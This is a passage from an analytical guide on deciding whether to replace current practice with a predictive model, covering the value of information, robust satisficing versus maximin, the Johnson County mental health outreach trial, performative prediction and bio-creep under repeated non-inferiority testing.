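The last figure is the expected value of perfect information, the most that the office should pay to learn the true saving before it decides. If the true saving is above €1, the office would adopt anyway and the knowledge changes nothing. If it is below €1, the office avoids the loss. Steps 4 to 6 combine into one formula,

N × s × [φ(z) − z(1 − Φ(z))],

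where N is the number of claims, s is the standard error, z is the distance from break-even in standard errors, φ is the height of the standard normal curve at z, and Φ is the area to its left.

Perfect information would be worth €18,000, and no real test provides it, so any further test that costs more than that is a waste of money. Repeating the trial at its original size would be worth only about €5,500. The office would also give up about €25,000 in expected savings if it kept using current practice for another month while it tested.

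Evidence is worth more when the estimate is closer to break-even or the decision will last longer. If the estimate had been €1, exactly at break-even, perfect information would have been worth about €81,000. With the original estimate, perfect information would be worth about €40,000 if the office expected to use the model for five years.

### The case for expected value

Claxton (1999), in *The irrelevance of inference*, argued that a health service should choose the treatment with the highest expected net benefit, whether or not the difference is statistically significant. Uncertainty then matters for a separate decision, whether to pay for more research. The argument also applies to the tax office because keeping current practice is itself a choice with an uncertain outcome. On these figures, that choice has an expected cost of €200,000.

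*Smaller clinical trials for decision making* illustrates the difference with data from a trial of a treatment that saved money and improved health. When the researchers reduced the number of patients, the main result became more likely to lose statistical significance, but the conclusion about whether to adopt the treatment hardly changed.

Calculating expected value requires a prior, and people may not agree on one. In 2016, the economists Charles Manski and Aleksey Tetenov proposed avoiding the need for a prior by making a trial large enough to keep the average loss from wrong choices below a set amount, whatever the truth is. The same measure can compare two rules for the tax office. For each rule, the table shows the average loss over possible trial results, calculated at the true saving that makes this average largest.

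| Rule | Worst average loss from adopting a bad model | Worst average loss from refusing a good one |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt if the estimate is above €1 | €35,000 | €35,000 |
| Adopt if the whole interval is above zero | €2,500 | €150,000 |

The €150,000 is the expected loss when the true saving is about €3.76. Refusing such a model costs the office €276,000, and a trial this size would fail to show superiority 55% of the time. A superiority test makes sense if a euro lost through a bad switch matters about 60 times as much as a euro lost by refusing a good model. It's hard to see why that would be true of staff time in a tax office, though it may be true of a drug that could kill people.

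Expected value also changes how large a test should be. Feit and Berman (2018), in *Test &amp; Roll*, consider a company that tries two versions of something on some of its customers and then gives the better one to everybody else. A larger test makes the final choice more reliable, but more people get the worse version during the test and fewer are left to benefit afterwards. If neither version looks better in advance, the most profitable number in each group is

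n = √[(N/4)(s/σ)² + (¾(s/σ)²)²] − ¾(s/σ)²,

where N is the total number of customers, s is the standard deviation of individual responses, and σ is the standard deviation of the versions' true averages.

In one example, 100,000 people will visit a website, and records of 2,101 earlier tests suggest how much two pages usually differ. To get the most clicks overall, the test should show each page to 2,284 visitors, whereas a conventional significance test would need 18,468 for each. The smaller test picks the worse page 10% of the time, compared with 3.6% for the larger one, yet it produces 476 more clicks in total because most of its mistakes happen when the pages are almost equally good and so lose few clicks. For an online advertising campaign with a million potential customers, the conventional formula gives a sample size of 4.8 million people per group, compared with 11,391 from the profit-based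 formula.

Feit and Berman assume that deploying either version costs nothing, so their result applies better to web pages than to a tax office that would have to spend €100,000 to switch. Few organisations also have thousands of earlier tests from which to estimate σ. Organisations that are unsure how large a test to run should make it somewhat larger, because in the website example a test that was too large lost less than one that was too small by the same amount.

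### Reasons to favour current practice

An expected value is only as good as the estimate behind it, and estimates for new models tend to err in the same direction.

The trial may have left out some losses. If the model makes each taxpayer spend four more minutes on a form, and the office values taxpayers' time at €30 an hour, the loss is €2 a claim, which cancels the net gain. The confidence interval doesn't account for this loss, because it covers only chance error in what the office measured.

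Some harms are also too rare to appear in a trial and impossible to reverse. A 2% chance of a failure costing €10 million, such as a leak of everybody's tax records, would cancel the €200,000 as well. The office can stop using a slow model after a month, but it can't recall leaked records.

The people who propose a model often choose where to test it and which costs to count, so the saving they measure may be too high. If earlier projects saved half as much as their sponsors had measured, the best estimate of the new model's saving is €1.50 a claim, and the expected net gain falls to €50,000.

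The strength of the evidence also depends on how many models the office tested. If it had tested ten models that saved nothing, each with a standard error of €2.04, the best of them would on average have appeared to save €3.14, so a €3 saving by the best of ten is about what chance alone would produce.

All of these are good reasons to lower the estimate, but weaker reasons to demand statistical significance, because a significance test is no stricter when the office has tried fifty candidates than when it has tried one. The main weakness in the six-step calculation is the flat prior, which makes a saving of €1,000 a claim as plausible in advance as a saving of €1. An office with records of earlier projects can replace that prior with one based on them, using the same correction that pulls a high test score towards the average for all candidates. Suppose earlier models saved nothing on average,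 and their savings had the standard deviations shown.

| Standard deviation of earlier models' true savings | Best estimate for this model | Expected net gain | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat prior | €3.00 | €200,000 | €18,000 |
| €2 | €1.47 | €47,000 | €37,000 |
| €1 | €0.58 | −€42,000 | €19,000 |

In the last row the office should keep current practice, as the superiority test recommended, but critics can now check the reason against the records. In the middle row it should still adopt the new model, though further evidence is worth twice as much as before. An office that makes this correction shouldn't also lower scores for having tried many candidates, because pulling every score towards the average already allows for that.

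### Whether caution is just status quo bias

People tend to prefer an option merely because it is already in place. William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser named this tendency status quo bias in 1988, after experiments in which people chose the same option more often when the question described it as the current arrangement. A director who keeps the old practice after a promising trial could be accused of this bias. Feit and Berman point out that a significance test doesn't indicate which version to use when the result isn't significant, and that many testers then keep the incumbent to be "conservative".

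One way to check for the bias is to swap the options. Suppose the tax office already used the model and somebody proposed going back to the old procedure. On the same evidence, the saving from going back would be −€3 a claim, with an interval from −€7 to €1. That doesn't show superiority either, so the office would keep the model. Under this rule, the choice depends on which procedure the office adopted first.

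Switching costs justify part of the difference. If a switch costs €1 a claim in either direction, the office should adopt the model when it saves more than €1 and go back only when it loses more than €1. Between those values, the office should keep whichever method it already uses. But the estimate of €3 is outside that range.

The stronger defence of current practice is that the office knows it better. Ben-Haim (2012), in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, calls this the innovation dilemma, in which the new option looks better but is less tested and may bring a wider range of unpleasant surprises. This defence would still hold if the model and current practice switched roles, because the office would already have found most of the faults in a model it had used for years. The defence weakens as the office gains experience with the new model, so a director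 who relies on it should be able to say how much experience would be enough.

Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, argues that an organisation should keep current practice that reliably meets its needs, but must change, even to something less familiar, if current practice clearly fails to meet them. He rejects both "always try to improve" and "if it's working, don't fix it" as general rules.

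### Robust satisficing

Ben-Haim's method for the cases in between is robust satisficing. The organisation sets a minimum acceptable outcome, then chooses the option that would still meet it under the widest range of error in its estimates.

Suppose an office has to choose between two models. Model A gets 90% of claims right in testing and model B gets 86%. Both will become less accurate if claims drift away from the kind used in the test, but A depends more on the details of the forms. For every 5% of claims that arrive in an unfamiliar format (one unit of drift), A's accuracy falls by 2 percentage points and B's by half a point. Nobody knows how much drift to expect.

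With a floor of 80%, A can lose 10 points, so it tolerates 10/2 = 5 units of drift. B can lose 6 points and tolerates 6/0.5 = 12 units. A robust satisficer chooses B, although A is the better model if nothing changes. In general, the robustness of option q is

α̂(q) = the largest α for which R(q, u) ≥ floor for every u within α of the best guess,

where u is the uncertain quantity, here drift, and R is the result.

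| Floor | Drift that A tolerates | Drift that B tolerates | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 1 unit | None, since B starts below the floor | A |
| 85% | 2.5 units | 2 units | A |
| 80% | 5 units | 12 units | B |

The better choice changes at a floor of about 84.7%, where the two models tolerate the same drift. An office with a high floor may therefore have to take the more fragile model, because the sturdier one performs too close to that floor. The office should set the floor before it sees this table, for the same reason it sets a margin before a trial.

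Simon recommended satisficing because people have limited time and computing ability. In *What Makes a Good Decision?*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2010) argue that it also makes sense when nobody can know the probabilities, however much computing power they have. For example, a student choosing a college can't put a meaningful number on the chance that the best biology professor will leave. But the student can see that a college with three good biologists would be hurt less by losing one than a college that has only one.

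They also argue that, even when probabilities are available, ranking several excellent options by estimated quality is mostly wasted effort, because the differences between them are often smaller than the uncertainty about each. The options may still differ a lot in how well they perform when things go wrong, so an office whose two best models are statistically tied can reasonably choose between them on that basis.

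One objection to robustness is that it is probability under another name, because tolerating 12 units of drift rather than 5 matters only if drift between 5 and 12 units has some chance of happening. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, take this objection seriously but think it may have an answer. In the example, the answer is simple. Whatever the probabilities are, drift is at least as likely to stay below 12 units as below 5, so B is at least as likely as A to stay above the floor. Ben-Haim (2010) cites theorems that extend this result to other cases under particular conditions.

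The simple answer depends on both models facing the same kind of drift. Suppose instead that A performs worse when forms change and B performs worse when experienced staff leave. Five units of one kind of drift can't be compared with 12 units of the other until somebody judges how likely each is, so the comparison again depends on probability. Organisations usually face this problem when they compare a model with their staff.

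Mogensen and Thorstad also ask why anyone should satisfice when they could optimise in a way that takes robustness into account. They suggest an analogy with approval voting, in which voters can support as many candidates as they like. An option counts as approved in each possible future where it would do acceptably well, and the option approved in the widest range of futures wins. The drawback is that two options tie if both meet the tax office's floor in every future anyone can think of, even if one saves twice as much money. The office should then use expected value to choose between them.

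### The objection that this is worst-case analysis

In 1945 the statistician Abraham Wald proposed the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst possible result is best. Sniedovich (2007), in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, uses a choice of sealed envelopes to show how cautious the rule is. One envelope contains either $201 or $202. Another could contain $2 or $500 million. Someone following maximin would take the first, because its worst result is $201 rather than $2.

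The mathematician Sniedovich proved that info-gap theory, Ben-Haim's formal version of robust satisficing, is a special case of Wald's maximin rule. The proof turns the problem into a game. The decision-maker picks an option and names an amount of drift, and an imaginary opponent then picks the most damaging drift up to that amount. The decision-maker scores the amount named if the option still meets the floor, and zero otherwise. With a floor of 80%, the best guaranteed score is 5 with model A and 12 with model B, so maximin picks B, and these scores exactly match the robustness calculation. Sniedovich (2011) gives a shorter proof in *A classical decision theoretic perspective on worst-case analysis* and calls the method "a Maximin model in disguise".

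Ben-Haim concedes that maximin can always describe a robust satisficer's choice after the fact, given a suitable limit on the uncertainty. But he argues that a decision-maker can't pick that limit for convenience, and that the two rules can then disagree. Suppose the office believes drift could reach 10 units and needs 85%. At 10 units, A falls to 70% and B to 81%, so B is the ordinary maximin choice. Neither model is sure to reach 85%, but A stays above 85% for 2.5 units of drift and B for only 2, so the robust satisficer picks A.

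Both are right about the mathematics. Sniedovich applies Wald's rule to the amount of drift tolerated, while Ben-Haim contrasts his method with applying the rule to the score. In the example, applying it to drift favours A, which makes sense if all scores below 85% are equally bad, for instance because the office would lose its licence to automate. If 70% is much worse than 81%, the office should apply the rule to the score and prefer B.

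Sniedovich's other criticism is more damaging in practice. The calculation works outwards from a best guess, which is likely to be poor under severe uncertainty. In one of his examples, an investor divides money between two assets and needs a return of at least 10. If the estimated returns are 16 and 14, the most robust choice is to put 60% in the first asset. If both estimates are 20, the most robust choice is an equal split. The investor therefore needs reliable estimates to know which choice is robust, and someone facing severe uncertainty doesn't have them.

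Ben-Haim replies that the method doesn't assume the guess is correct. It measures how wrong the guess can be, usually with no upper limit on the errors considered. That is a fair description, but the result still depends on the guess it starts from. If the test overstated B's accuracy and the true figure today is 79%, B is already below the floor and has none of the 12 units of tolerance calculated for it.

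Repeating the calculation under several sets of assumptions is a sensible response. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed a related approach called Robust Decision Making, which tests each option in many simulated futures. Mogensen and Thorstad describe a study from 2000 that compared carbon taxes and technology subsidies under 1,611 combinations of assumptions. The tax office could do something similar in a spreadsheet with a few dozen combinations of starting accuracy, drift and staff turnover.

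### Choosing a verdict

Adopting the model and rejecting it are not the only possible decisions.

| Verdict | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Adopt | The expected net gain is positive after deductions for bias and unmeasured losses, the model meets every floor, and further testing would cost more than it is worth |
| Adopt for some cases | The model does well on one group of cases and badly on another, and staff can tell the groups apart when a case arrives |
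| Extend the test | The decision is close or will last for years, and a feasible test is worth more than it costs, including the cost of delay |
| Keep the baseline | The expected net gain is negative after deductions, the model fails a floor, or it could do serious harm that nobody can reverse |
| Improve the baseline | A cheap change to current practice would bring most of the benefit |

The last option is worth checking first, because it changes what the model has to beat. Suppose the tax office could introduce a checklist for €10,000 that saves €2.50 a claim, a net gain of €240,000. The model is worth €200,000 on its own. If the model would save only another 50 cents a claim once the checklist is in place, adding it would save €50,000 and cost €100,000. The housing department faces the same question with the fire department's records.

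Adopting the model for some cases can be better than adopting it for all of them. An average saving of €3 could come from saving €5 on each of 80,000 online claims and losing €5 on each of 20,000 paper claims. Using the model only for online claims would then raise the net gain from €200,000 to €300,000. But an estimate based on a fifth of the cases is much less precise. If paper claims made up the same share of the trial and their savings vary as much as those on other claims, the interval for their €5 loss runs from a loss of about €14 to a gain of €4. The office should trust such a split more if it named the groups before the trial and can explain the difference, for example because the software misreads handwriting. If it found the split by searching through 30 possible groups, it should test the split again.

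A longer test helps only if it can answer the question that is holding up the decision. Another thousand claims would narrow the interval around €3 but would reveal little about a data leak that might happen once in 50 years. The office needs a security review to assess that risk.

An organisation can also adopt a model provisionally. Researchers at the University of York have studied how health agencies should decide on approvals that they might later withdraw because of new research. Provisional adoption suits a model whose expected gain is positive but uncertain, provided the organisation keeps the staff and records it would need to return to the old procedure. If it would have to dismiss the only people who know that procedure, the adoption is permanent in practice, and the organisation should require stronger evidence first.

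A decision to keep current practice needs as much explanation as a decision to change it. "The difference wasn't significant" is not enough, because that would also be true of an excellent model in a very small trial. The tax office might write that earlier models saved almost nothing, that its best estimate of this model's saving is therefore €0.58 a claim, and that it will reconsider if the cost of switching falls below €58,000.

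## The whole procedure in one case: mental health outreach in Johnson County, Kansas

Johnson County is a suburban county of about 600,000 people next to Kansas City. Its mental health centre usually learned that somebody needed help only after an arrest or a crisis. In 2016 the county and a group of university researchers began building a model to find people earlier, so outreach workers could offer them care before they went back to jail. The researchers tested one model on past records and a later one in a randomised trial, so the project covers most of the steps described so far.

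### The first test, on records from 2015

Salomon and colleagues linked the records of the jail, the ambulance service and the mental health centre. The county could contact 200 people a year, so the researchers judged each version of the model by its precision at k, with k = 200. They used data from 2011 to 2014 to choose among several hundred versions, then tested the chosen one on data from 2015, which they had set aside. Of the 200 people it ranked highest, 102 (51%) went to jail that year.

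They compared it with two simple rules. The first used only whether a person had been in jail in the past year, and 40% of the 200 people picked that way returned. The second also used whether the person's contacts with the three services were more than 611 days apart on average, and 42% of those picked returned.

The model's 9-point lead over the better rule could be luck. If the two lists were independent samples of 200 people each, the 95% interval for the difference would be about −1 to 19 points. But both methods ranked the same people and probably picked many of the same names. If they shared 100 names, and 47 of the model's other 100 went to jail compared with 29 of the rule's, the interval would be about 2 to 16 points. The manuscript doesn't give the overlap, so we can't calculate the actual interval.

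The model did better on a second measure. The 102 people it found spent 6,762 days in jail that year, 37% more than those on the two-question rule's list. A county that wants to prevent long stays may care more about days in jail than about the number of people found.

### A later model and a stronger rule

By 2019 the researchers had added police data and narrowed the population to people released from jail in the past three years. Rodolfa, Yoder and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach*, report that 82 of the 100 people this model ranked highest returned to jail within a year. That was 12% more than the county would have found by ranking people by how many times they were booked into jail in the previous year, which implies that the simpler ranking would have found about 73.

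The model's lead over the best simple rule was therefore 21% in the first study and 12% in the second. The populations and list lengths differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a better rule in the second study is a likely reason for the drop. The one-question rule in the first study treated someone with one recent booking the same as someone with six. Counting the bookings uses more information and takes no more effort.

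The score of 82 is also less trustworthy than the earlier 51%. The researchers chose the model by its average performance over 65 monthly validation sets, including the one that produced the 82. This probably inflated the score only slightly, since one month in 65 had little influence on the choice, although neighbouring months share most of their outcomes. Chance matters more, because if we treat the lists as independent samples of 100, the interval for their 9-point difference runs from about −3 to 20.

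### How the trial worked

A model that predicts who will return to jail doesn't necessarily predict who will benefit from a phone call. The researchers suspected that the people at highest risk might need far more help than outreach could offer, and that people at moderate risk would benefit more from it. They designed the trial to test both the predictions and this suspicion.

1. When a person first appeared in the data, chance assigned them to the outreach group or the comparison group, where they stayed.
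2. Each month the model ranked about 8,000 county residents who had a history of mental health needs and had left jail in the past three years.
3. The county's crisis team received 100 names from the outreach group. Forty came from the very top of the ranking, 40 at random from the middle fifth, and 20 at random from the bottom two fifths.
4. The researchers drew a matching list from the comparison group and followed everybody for a year.

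The team didn't know anyone's tier or rank, so it had no reason to try harder with some people than with others. Staff phoned first, then knocked on the door. People in the comparison group could still use every existing service, and the team could handle at most 100 names a month, so the trial didn't withhold care that the county could otherwise have given. The researchers compared everyone on the lists, including people the team never reached, which is the right comparison for a county that also has to pay for failed attempts.

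The paper gives two different sizes for the trial. Its text says 3,221 people took part between May 2019 and January 2020, but the group sizes in its table add up to 1,523. The smaller number is almost certainly the right one for the results. Nine months of lists, with 100 names in each group, have room for at most 1,800 people. The published standard error for bookings in the highest tier, 4.5 points, also fits the table's 508 people, whereas the 1,009 given in the text would produce about 3.2. (The preprint still contains drafting notes between its authors, so an uncorrected number isn't surprising.)

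### Results for the people at highest risk

In the comparison group, 51% of the highest tier returned to jail within a year, far more than in the other two tiers, so the ranking worked on new cases. The figure is well below 82%, partly because the trial left people off the lists for a year after they had appeared on two monthly lists, and so had to select people lower in the ranking. Bookings across the county also fell by about 40% in the pandemic.

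The table shows the estimated effect of outreach on the highest tier. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if outreach had no effect.

| Outcome within a year | Without outreach | Effect of outreach | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the county's mental health services | 16% | +10.8 points | 0.002 |
| Entered one of the centre's programmes | 10% | +4.5 points | 0.10 |
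| Needed an ambulance | 17% | −2.9 points | 0.37 |
| Arrested in one of the two largest cities | 24% | −6.0 points | 0.10 |
| Booked into the county jail | 51% | −3.7 points | 0.41 |
| Days in the county jail | 44.1 | −11.8 days | 0.08 |

The increase in service use is well supported. The researchers did not count outreach calls or paperwork as service use, so the programme's own calls did not inflate the figure.

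The evidence on jail is much weaker. Rodolfa and colleagues argue that the criminal justice results are consistent, since arrests, bookings and days in jail all fell. But an arrest often leads to a booking, and a booking to days in jail, so the three falls are weaker evidence than three independent results would be. The researchers also looked at six outcomes in each of three tiers, and about two of those 18 comparisons should have p-values of 0.10 or less by chance alone. They had expected the middle tier to benefit most, but concentrated on the highest tier after seeing that effects in the other two were small and inconsistent. The result for service use is strong enough to withstand these objections, unlike the result for days in jail. The count of days also leaves out state prison, so somebody who went there would appear to have spent less time locked up.

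The pandemic began during everybody's follow-up year. Police and courts sent fewer people to jail, and the crisis team sent letters instead of knocking on doors. The estimated effect on bookings was −5.4 points for people who joined before October 2019, and so had at least six months of normal conditions, and −1.7 points for those who joined later. That fits the idea that the pandemic weakened the programme, but the 3.7-point gap has a standard error of roughly 10 points. Service use rose by about the same amount in both groups.

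### Applying the decision rules to bookings

The estimate of −3.7 points with a standard error of 4.5 gives a 95% interval from −12.5 to +5.1 points.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does outreach reduce bookings? (superiority) | Not shown, because the interval includes zero |
| Does it increase bookings by less than 5 points? (non-inferiority) | Not shown, because the interval ends at 5.1 |
| Is a reduction more likely than an increase? | Yes, with a probability of about 79% if every effect was equally plausible beforehand |

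The trial had no non-inferiority margin, and the 5-point margin here is only an illustration. With a margin of 6 points, the programme would have passed.

The trial was too small for a superiority test on bookings. It had an 80% chance of detecting a reduction only if the true reduction was at least about 12.6 points, or a quarter of all bookings in the tier. Detecting a reduction of 3.7 points would have required about 2,860 people in each group. Enrolling that many at the highest tier's enrollment rate would have taken more than eight years.

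Calculating expected value is more useful to the county, because outreach is cheap. In *Reducing Re-arrests through Light Touch Mental Health Outreach*, a study of another programme run by the same county, Batistich, Evans and Phillips (2021) put the cost of staff time at $2.85 a minute, with about 4 minutes for a call and 25 for a visit. Two calls and two visits would therefore cost $165 per person. If outreach saves 11.8 days in jail, it pays for itself when a day out of jail is worth at least $14, or $28 if the true saving is half as large. This leaves out the cost of the extra treatment and the value of whatever else the crisis team would have done with its time. The county hired nobody for the trial, and Rodolfa and colleagues point out that there is little evidence on how much good the team's other work does.

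These numbers made it reasonable to keep contacting people in the highest tier, stop drawing names from the lower ones, and continue measuring. In an undated article that cites figures up to 2022, Policy Research Associates describes the outreach as in use and reports that the county is piloting a similar model for people at risk of overdose or suicide.

### What the trial did not compare

Both groups in the trial came from the model's ranking, and only one got extra outreach, so the trial measured the effect of the outreach. It can't show whether the model's list is better than a list from a simple rule, which the county would need to know before paying to maintain a model.

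A rough calculation suggests how much the choice of list matters. A reduction of 3.7 points from 51% means that outreach prevents about 7% of returns to jail. Without outreach, 82 of every 100 people on the model's list would return to jail, compared with 73 of every 100 on the list ranked by bookings. If outreach prevents the same share of returns on both lists, the model's list would keep about 0.6 more people out of jail per 100 contacts, or about 8 a year at 1,200 contacts. No trial the county could run would detect a difference that small, so the county has to decide from past records and the cost of running the model. In the first study, Salomon and colleagues similarly advised agencies to find out how well simple rules work before taking on a system that is expensive to build and maintain.

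The county was also already using a simple rule. Since November 2016, jail staff have asked everyone they book eight questions about symptoms and past treatment. Since March 2017, a county team has tried to contact residents whose answers suggest a serious mental illness, usually within a day of their release. Batistich and colleagues compared these residents with people from neighbouring counties who left the same jail but weren't eligible. After the programme began, the share back in jail within 60 days fell by 7.8 percentage points more among residents than in the comparison group. The programme cost about $15 a person. The estimate after a year was similar but less precise.

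That doesn't show that the eight questions are better than the model, because the study wasn't randomised and assumes that residents and non-residents would otherwise have changed in the same way. The model's trial also set a harder test, since it measured the benefit of adding further outreach to this programme. But the two approaches aim at many of the same people, as more than 80% of the model's top 100 had left jail within the previous 60 days. In the model's favour, only 10 of its top 100 in January 2019 had any contact with the mental health centre in the following month, so the existing programmes seem to have been missing most of them. The jail programme reached only 45% of eligible people and connected 27% with care. The county could have used the same 100 monthly contacts to try harder to reach the rest, but nobody has tested this.

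The trial also skipped part of the ranking. It drew names from the very top and from the middle fifth, which starts at about the 3,200th person. If the county doubled its capacity, most of the new names would come from the untested part in between.

### Who the list missed

In the first study, Black people made up about 16% of both the top 200 and everybody else. Those equal shares don't show whether the list was fair, because they don't account for how many people in each racial group would return to jail. Recall is a better measure for a programme that offers help. Here, it means the share of the people who will return to jail who are on the list.

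Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, measured recall for lists of 500 people in Johnson County. Recall was about 50% higher for white people than for everyone else, and between 40% and 100% higher than for Black people, depending on the period. A white person who would return to jail was therefore more likely to be offered help.

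Their correction gives each group its own cut-off. Suppose 1,000 white people and 500 Black people would return to jail, and the list includes 225 of those white people and 75 of those Black people. Recall is then 22.5% for white people and 15% for Black people. Equal recall of 20% would require the list to include 200 and 100 of them, respectively. If about half of the people near the cut-off in each group would return to jail, the county can achieve this by moving 50 places from white people to Black people. It loses 25 correct picks and gains 25, so the list is as accurate as before.

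The real data gave much the same result. When the researchers set the number of places for each group using one period and applied it to the next, recall for Black and white people was nearly equal. In an initial test across many models, precision fell by an average of 0.06 percentage points. Results for Hispanic people, a smaller group, varied more. The researchers suspect that the correction reduces accuracy so little because the list is short and people near the cut-off in every group are at high risk, so it might reduce accuracy more on a much longer list. They also leave open the legal questions that the correction raises.

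Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021) found in *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* that hiding race from the Johnson County models made them slightly less fair on average, since other records carry much of the same information. Using a separate cut-off for each racial group removed the disparity.

The field trial ranked people by their uncorrected scores. Rodolfa and colleagues planned to add the correction before regular use, so the trial doesn't show how outreach works with the corrected list.

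### How later work has cited the first study

De Unánue and Sobrino say the first study led to a smaller and more equitable holding population than the rule that court services used. But the 2017 manuscript reports only how predictions on past data compared with simulated rules, and it leaves bias to future work. The model was meant to choose people for mental health outreach and had no part in decisions about whom to hold before trial.

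De Unánue and Sobrino cite the version published in 2018 by Bauman and colleagues. Its abstract again reports predictions and does not mention whether the jail population changed. It describes the model as 1.5 times as good as a simple rule, which implies that the rule found about 34%, compared with the manuscript's 40% and 42%. Anyone quoting the improvement should therefore say which version it comes from.

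The timing also counts against the claim. After the first study, the county's director of corrections, Robert Sullivan, wrote that the system was on track to start running in 2018. It wasn't running yet, so it couldn't have changed who was in jail. The later finding on recall makes "more equitable" even harder to defend.

Readers could easily make a similar mistake with the Policy Research Associates article, which describes the model and then reports a 23% fall in reoffending. That figure is for the outreach that follows the eight jail questions. The evidence to cite for the model is the randomised trial that began in 2019, which found a clear increase in the use of mental health services and an uncertain reduction in jail.

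## Checking the comparison after the model has replaced the old practice

The pandemic changed Johnson County's police, courts and outreach before its trial was over. Every comparison goes out of date, though usually less dramatically. Suppose the travel insurer's model passes its test and takes over in April 2027. From then on nobody decides claims the old way, so nobody knows how well it would be doing. The assessors get out of practice, and customers learn how to describe a lost bag so that the claim gets paid.

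De Unánue and Sobrino conclude that oversight can't be a one-time certificate, because they see an audit before deployment as capturing a changing system at one moment. That seems right, but it makes their baseline rule harder to follow, because once the model replaces the old practice, the model is current practice.

Loss of skill can also distort a later comparison. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. When doctors worked without the AI, they found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so something else may explain part of the drop. If the insurer's assessors similarly slipped from 90% to 85%, a model that was right 87% of the time would beat them, even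 though it was worse than the practice it had replaced.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if acting on it influences the outcome it predicts. One of their examples is a bank that charges more interest to borrowers it predicts are risky, which makes them more likely to default.

Suppose 10% of a group of borrowers would default at the ordinary interest rate. For each percentage point of predicted risk, the bank adds enough interest to raise the true risk by half a point. Each year the analysts retrain the model on the latest defaults.

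| Year | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 15% |
| 2 | 15% | 17.5% |
| 3 | 17.5% | 18.75% |
| Eventually | 20% | 20% |

The predictions settle at 10/(1 − 0.5) = 20%, where they equal the default rate they cause. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, because retraining it on the data it produces yields the same model. The model is perfectly calibrated at this point, although it has doubled the number of defaults.

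A performatively optimal model is one with the smallest average error on the data that results from its use. In this example, a prediction p, written as a proportion, gives an average squared error of 0.10 + 0.3p. The stable model has an average error of 0.16, while a model that predicts no defaults has an average error of 0.10. The model that predicts no defaults is wrong about the 10% of people who still default, but its average error is smaller because fewer people default when it is used.

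The smallest error doesn't guarantee a good result either. In another example from the same paper, two groups start with different chances of some outcome, say 60% and 40%, and each prediction moves the true chance by a quarter of the prediction's distance from 50%. The stable model predicts about 63% and 37%, correctly. The model with the smallest error predicts 70% and 30%, although the true figures become 65% and 35%. Its error is slightly smaller because its predictions push the groups further apart, which makes their members' outcomes easier to predict.

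An organisation can reduce its model's error by understanding people better or by making them more predictable. In their review *Performative Prediction* (published in a statistics journal in 2025), Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call the first learning and the second steering. The error figure alone doesn't show which has happened. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proved that social events can always be predicted accurately, however the predictions affect them, but also showed that the accurate predictions are often undesirable.

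Retraining doesn't always settle on a stable model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it does if changing the model changes the data little enough and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. In the bank's case, each round halves the remaining distance to 20%. But suppose landlords in one district repair everything when the model ranks their buildings as dangerous, and let the buildings decay when it ranks them as safe. Every ranking is then wrong by the time the next records come in, and every retraining reverses it.

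Analysts can easily check for stability by retraining the model on current data and seeing whether anything improves. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data never contradict them even when a better model exists. De Unánue and Sobrino suggest combining stability with continuous monitoring and institutional feedback. The choice of what to monitor matters, because the bank's analysts would see perfect accuracy every month while defaults stayed at twice their old level.

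The opposite mistake is to abandon a model because its success has lowered its measured accuracy. Suppose an outreach list names 100 people, 50 of whom would otherwise return to jail, and outreach prevents 20 of those returns. Measured precision falls from 50% to 30%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe the same logic in an evaluation of a Wisconsin system that warns schools which pupils may drop out. If the warnings help, some of the predicted dropouts should not happen. A fall in accuracy can therefore mean either that the model is predicting less well or that the help is working, and the organisation needs a comparison group to tell which.

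Checking the comparison also requires a record of every score at the time of the decision. According to the review, researchers can separate the effect of a prediction from the effect of the facts behind it if the organisation has suitably randomised some predictions. They generally can't if every score is a smooth, fixed function of those facts.

### How standards slip over several replacements

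Suppose an office gets 90% of cases right and replaces its system three times, each time allowing the new one to be 2 points worse than the last. The office can end up at 84% accuracy without failing a test. Medical researchers call this bio-creep. It can happen when a drug slightly worse than the standard treatment becomes the standard for the next trial.

A properly run test makes it unlikely that performance will fall by the full margin at each replacement. A candidate that is worse by the whole margin has only a 2.5% chance of passing, though a supplier that submits 40 such candidates can expect one to pass. Candidates with smaller losses pass more often, and a larger test makes them even more likely to pass. With 45,000 cases per group, a candidate that is 1.5 points worse passes a test with a 2-point margin about 70% of the time. Three candidates in a row, each 1.5 points worse than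 the last, would all pass about a third of the time and leave the office at 85.5%.

Evidence from medicine suggests that the danger is real but uncommon. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that 43 of 175 applications for new types of drug from 2002 to 2009 included non-inferiority trials. The regulator approved 18 on that evidence. Karst (2010), in *GAO Issues Report on Non-Inferiority Studies*, reports that the auditors found no evidence of bio-creep, although 18 approvals probably included few long chains of comparisons in which it could have appeared. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, collected results from 63 registered trials and found that the new treatments were slightly better on average.

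*Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* (Gladstone and Vach, 2014), a later study from the same university, is less reassuring. Gladstone and Vach examined the margins of 174 trials and assumed that 69% of the new treatments entering such trials are at least slightly worse than the old ones. If so, a treatment that passed the median trial would still have a 56% chance of being worse. That figure depends heavily on the assumption, and the earlier finding of a positive average effect gives some reason to doubt it. Still, the study shows that many margins are too wide to filter out many worse treatments.

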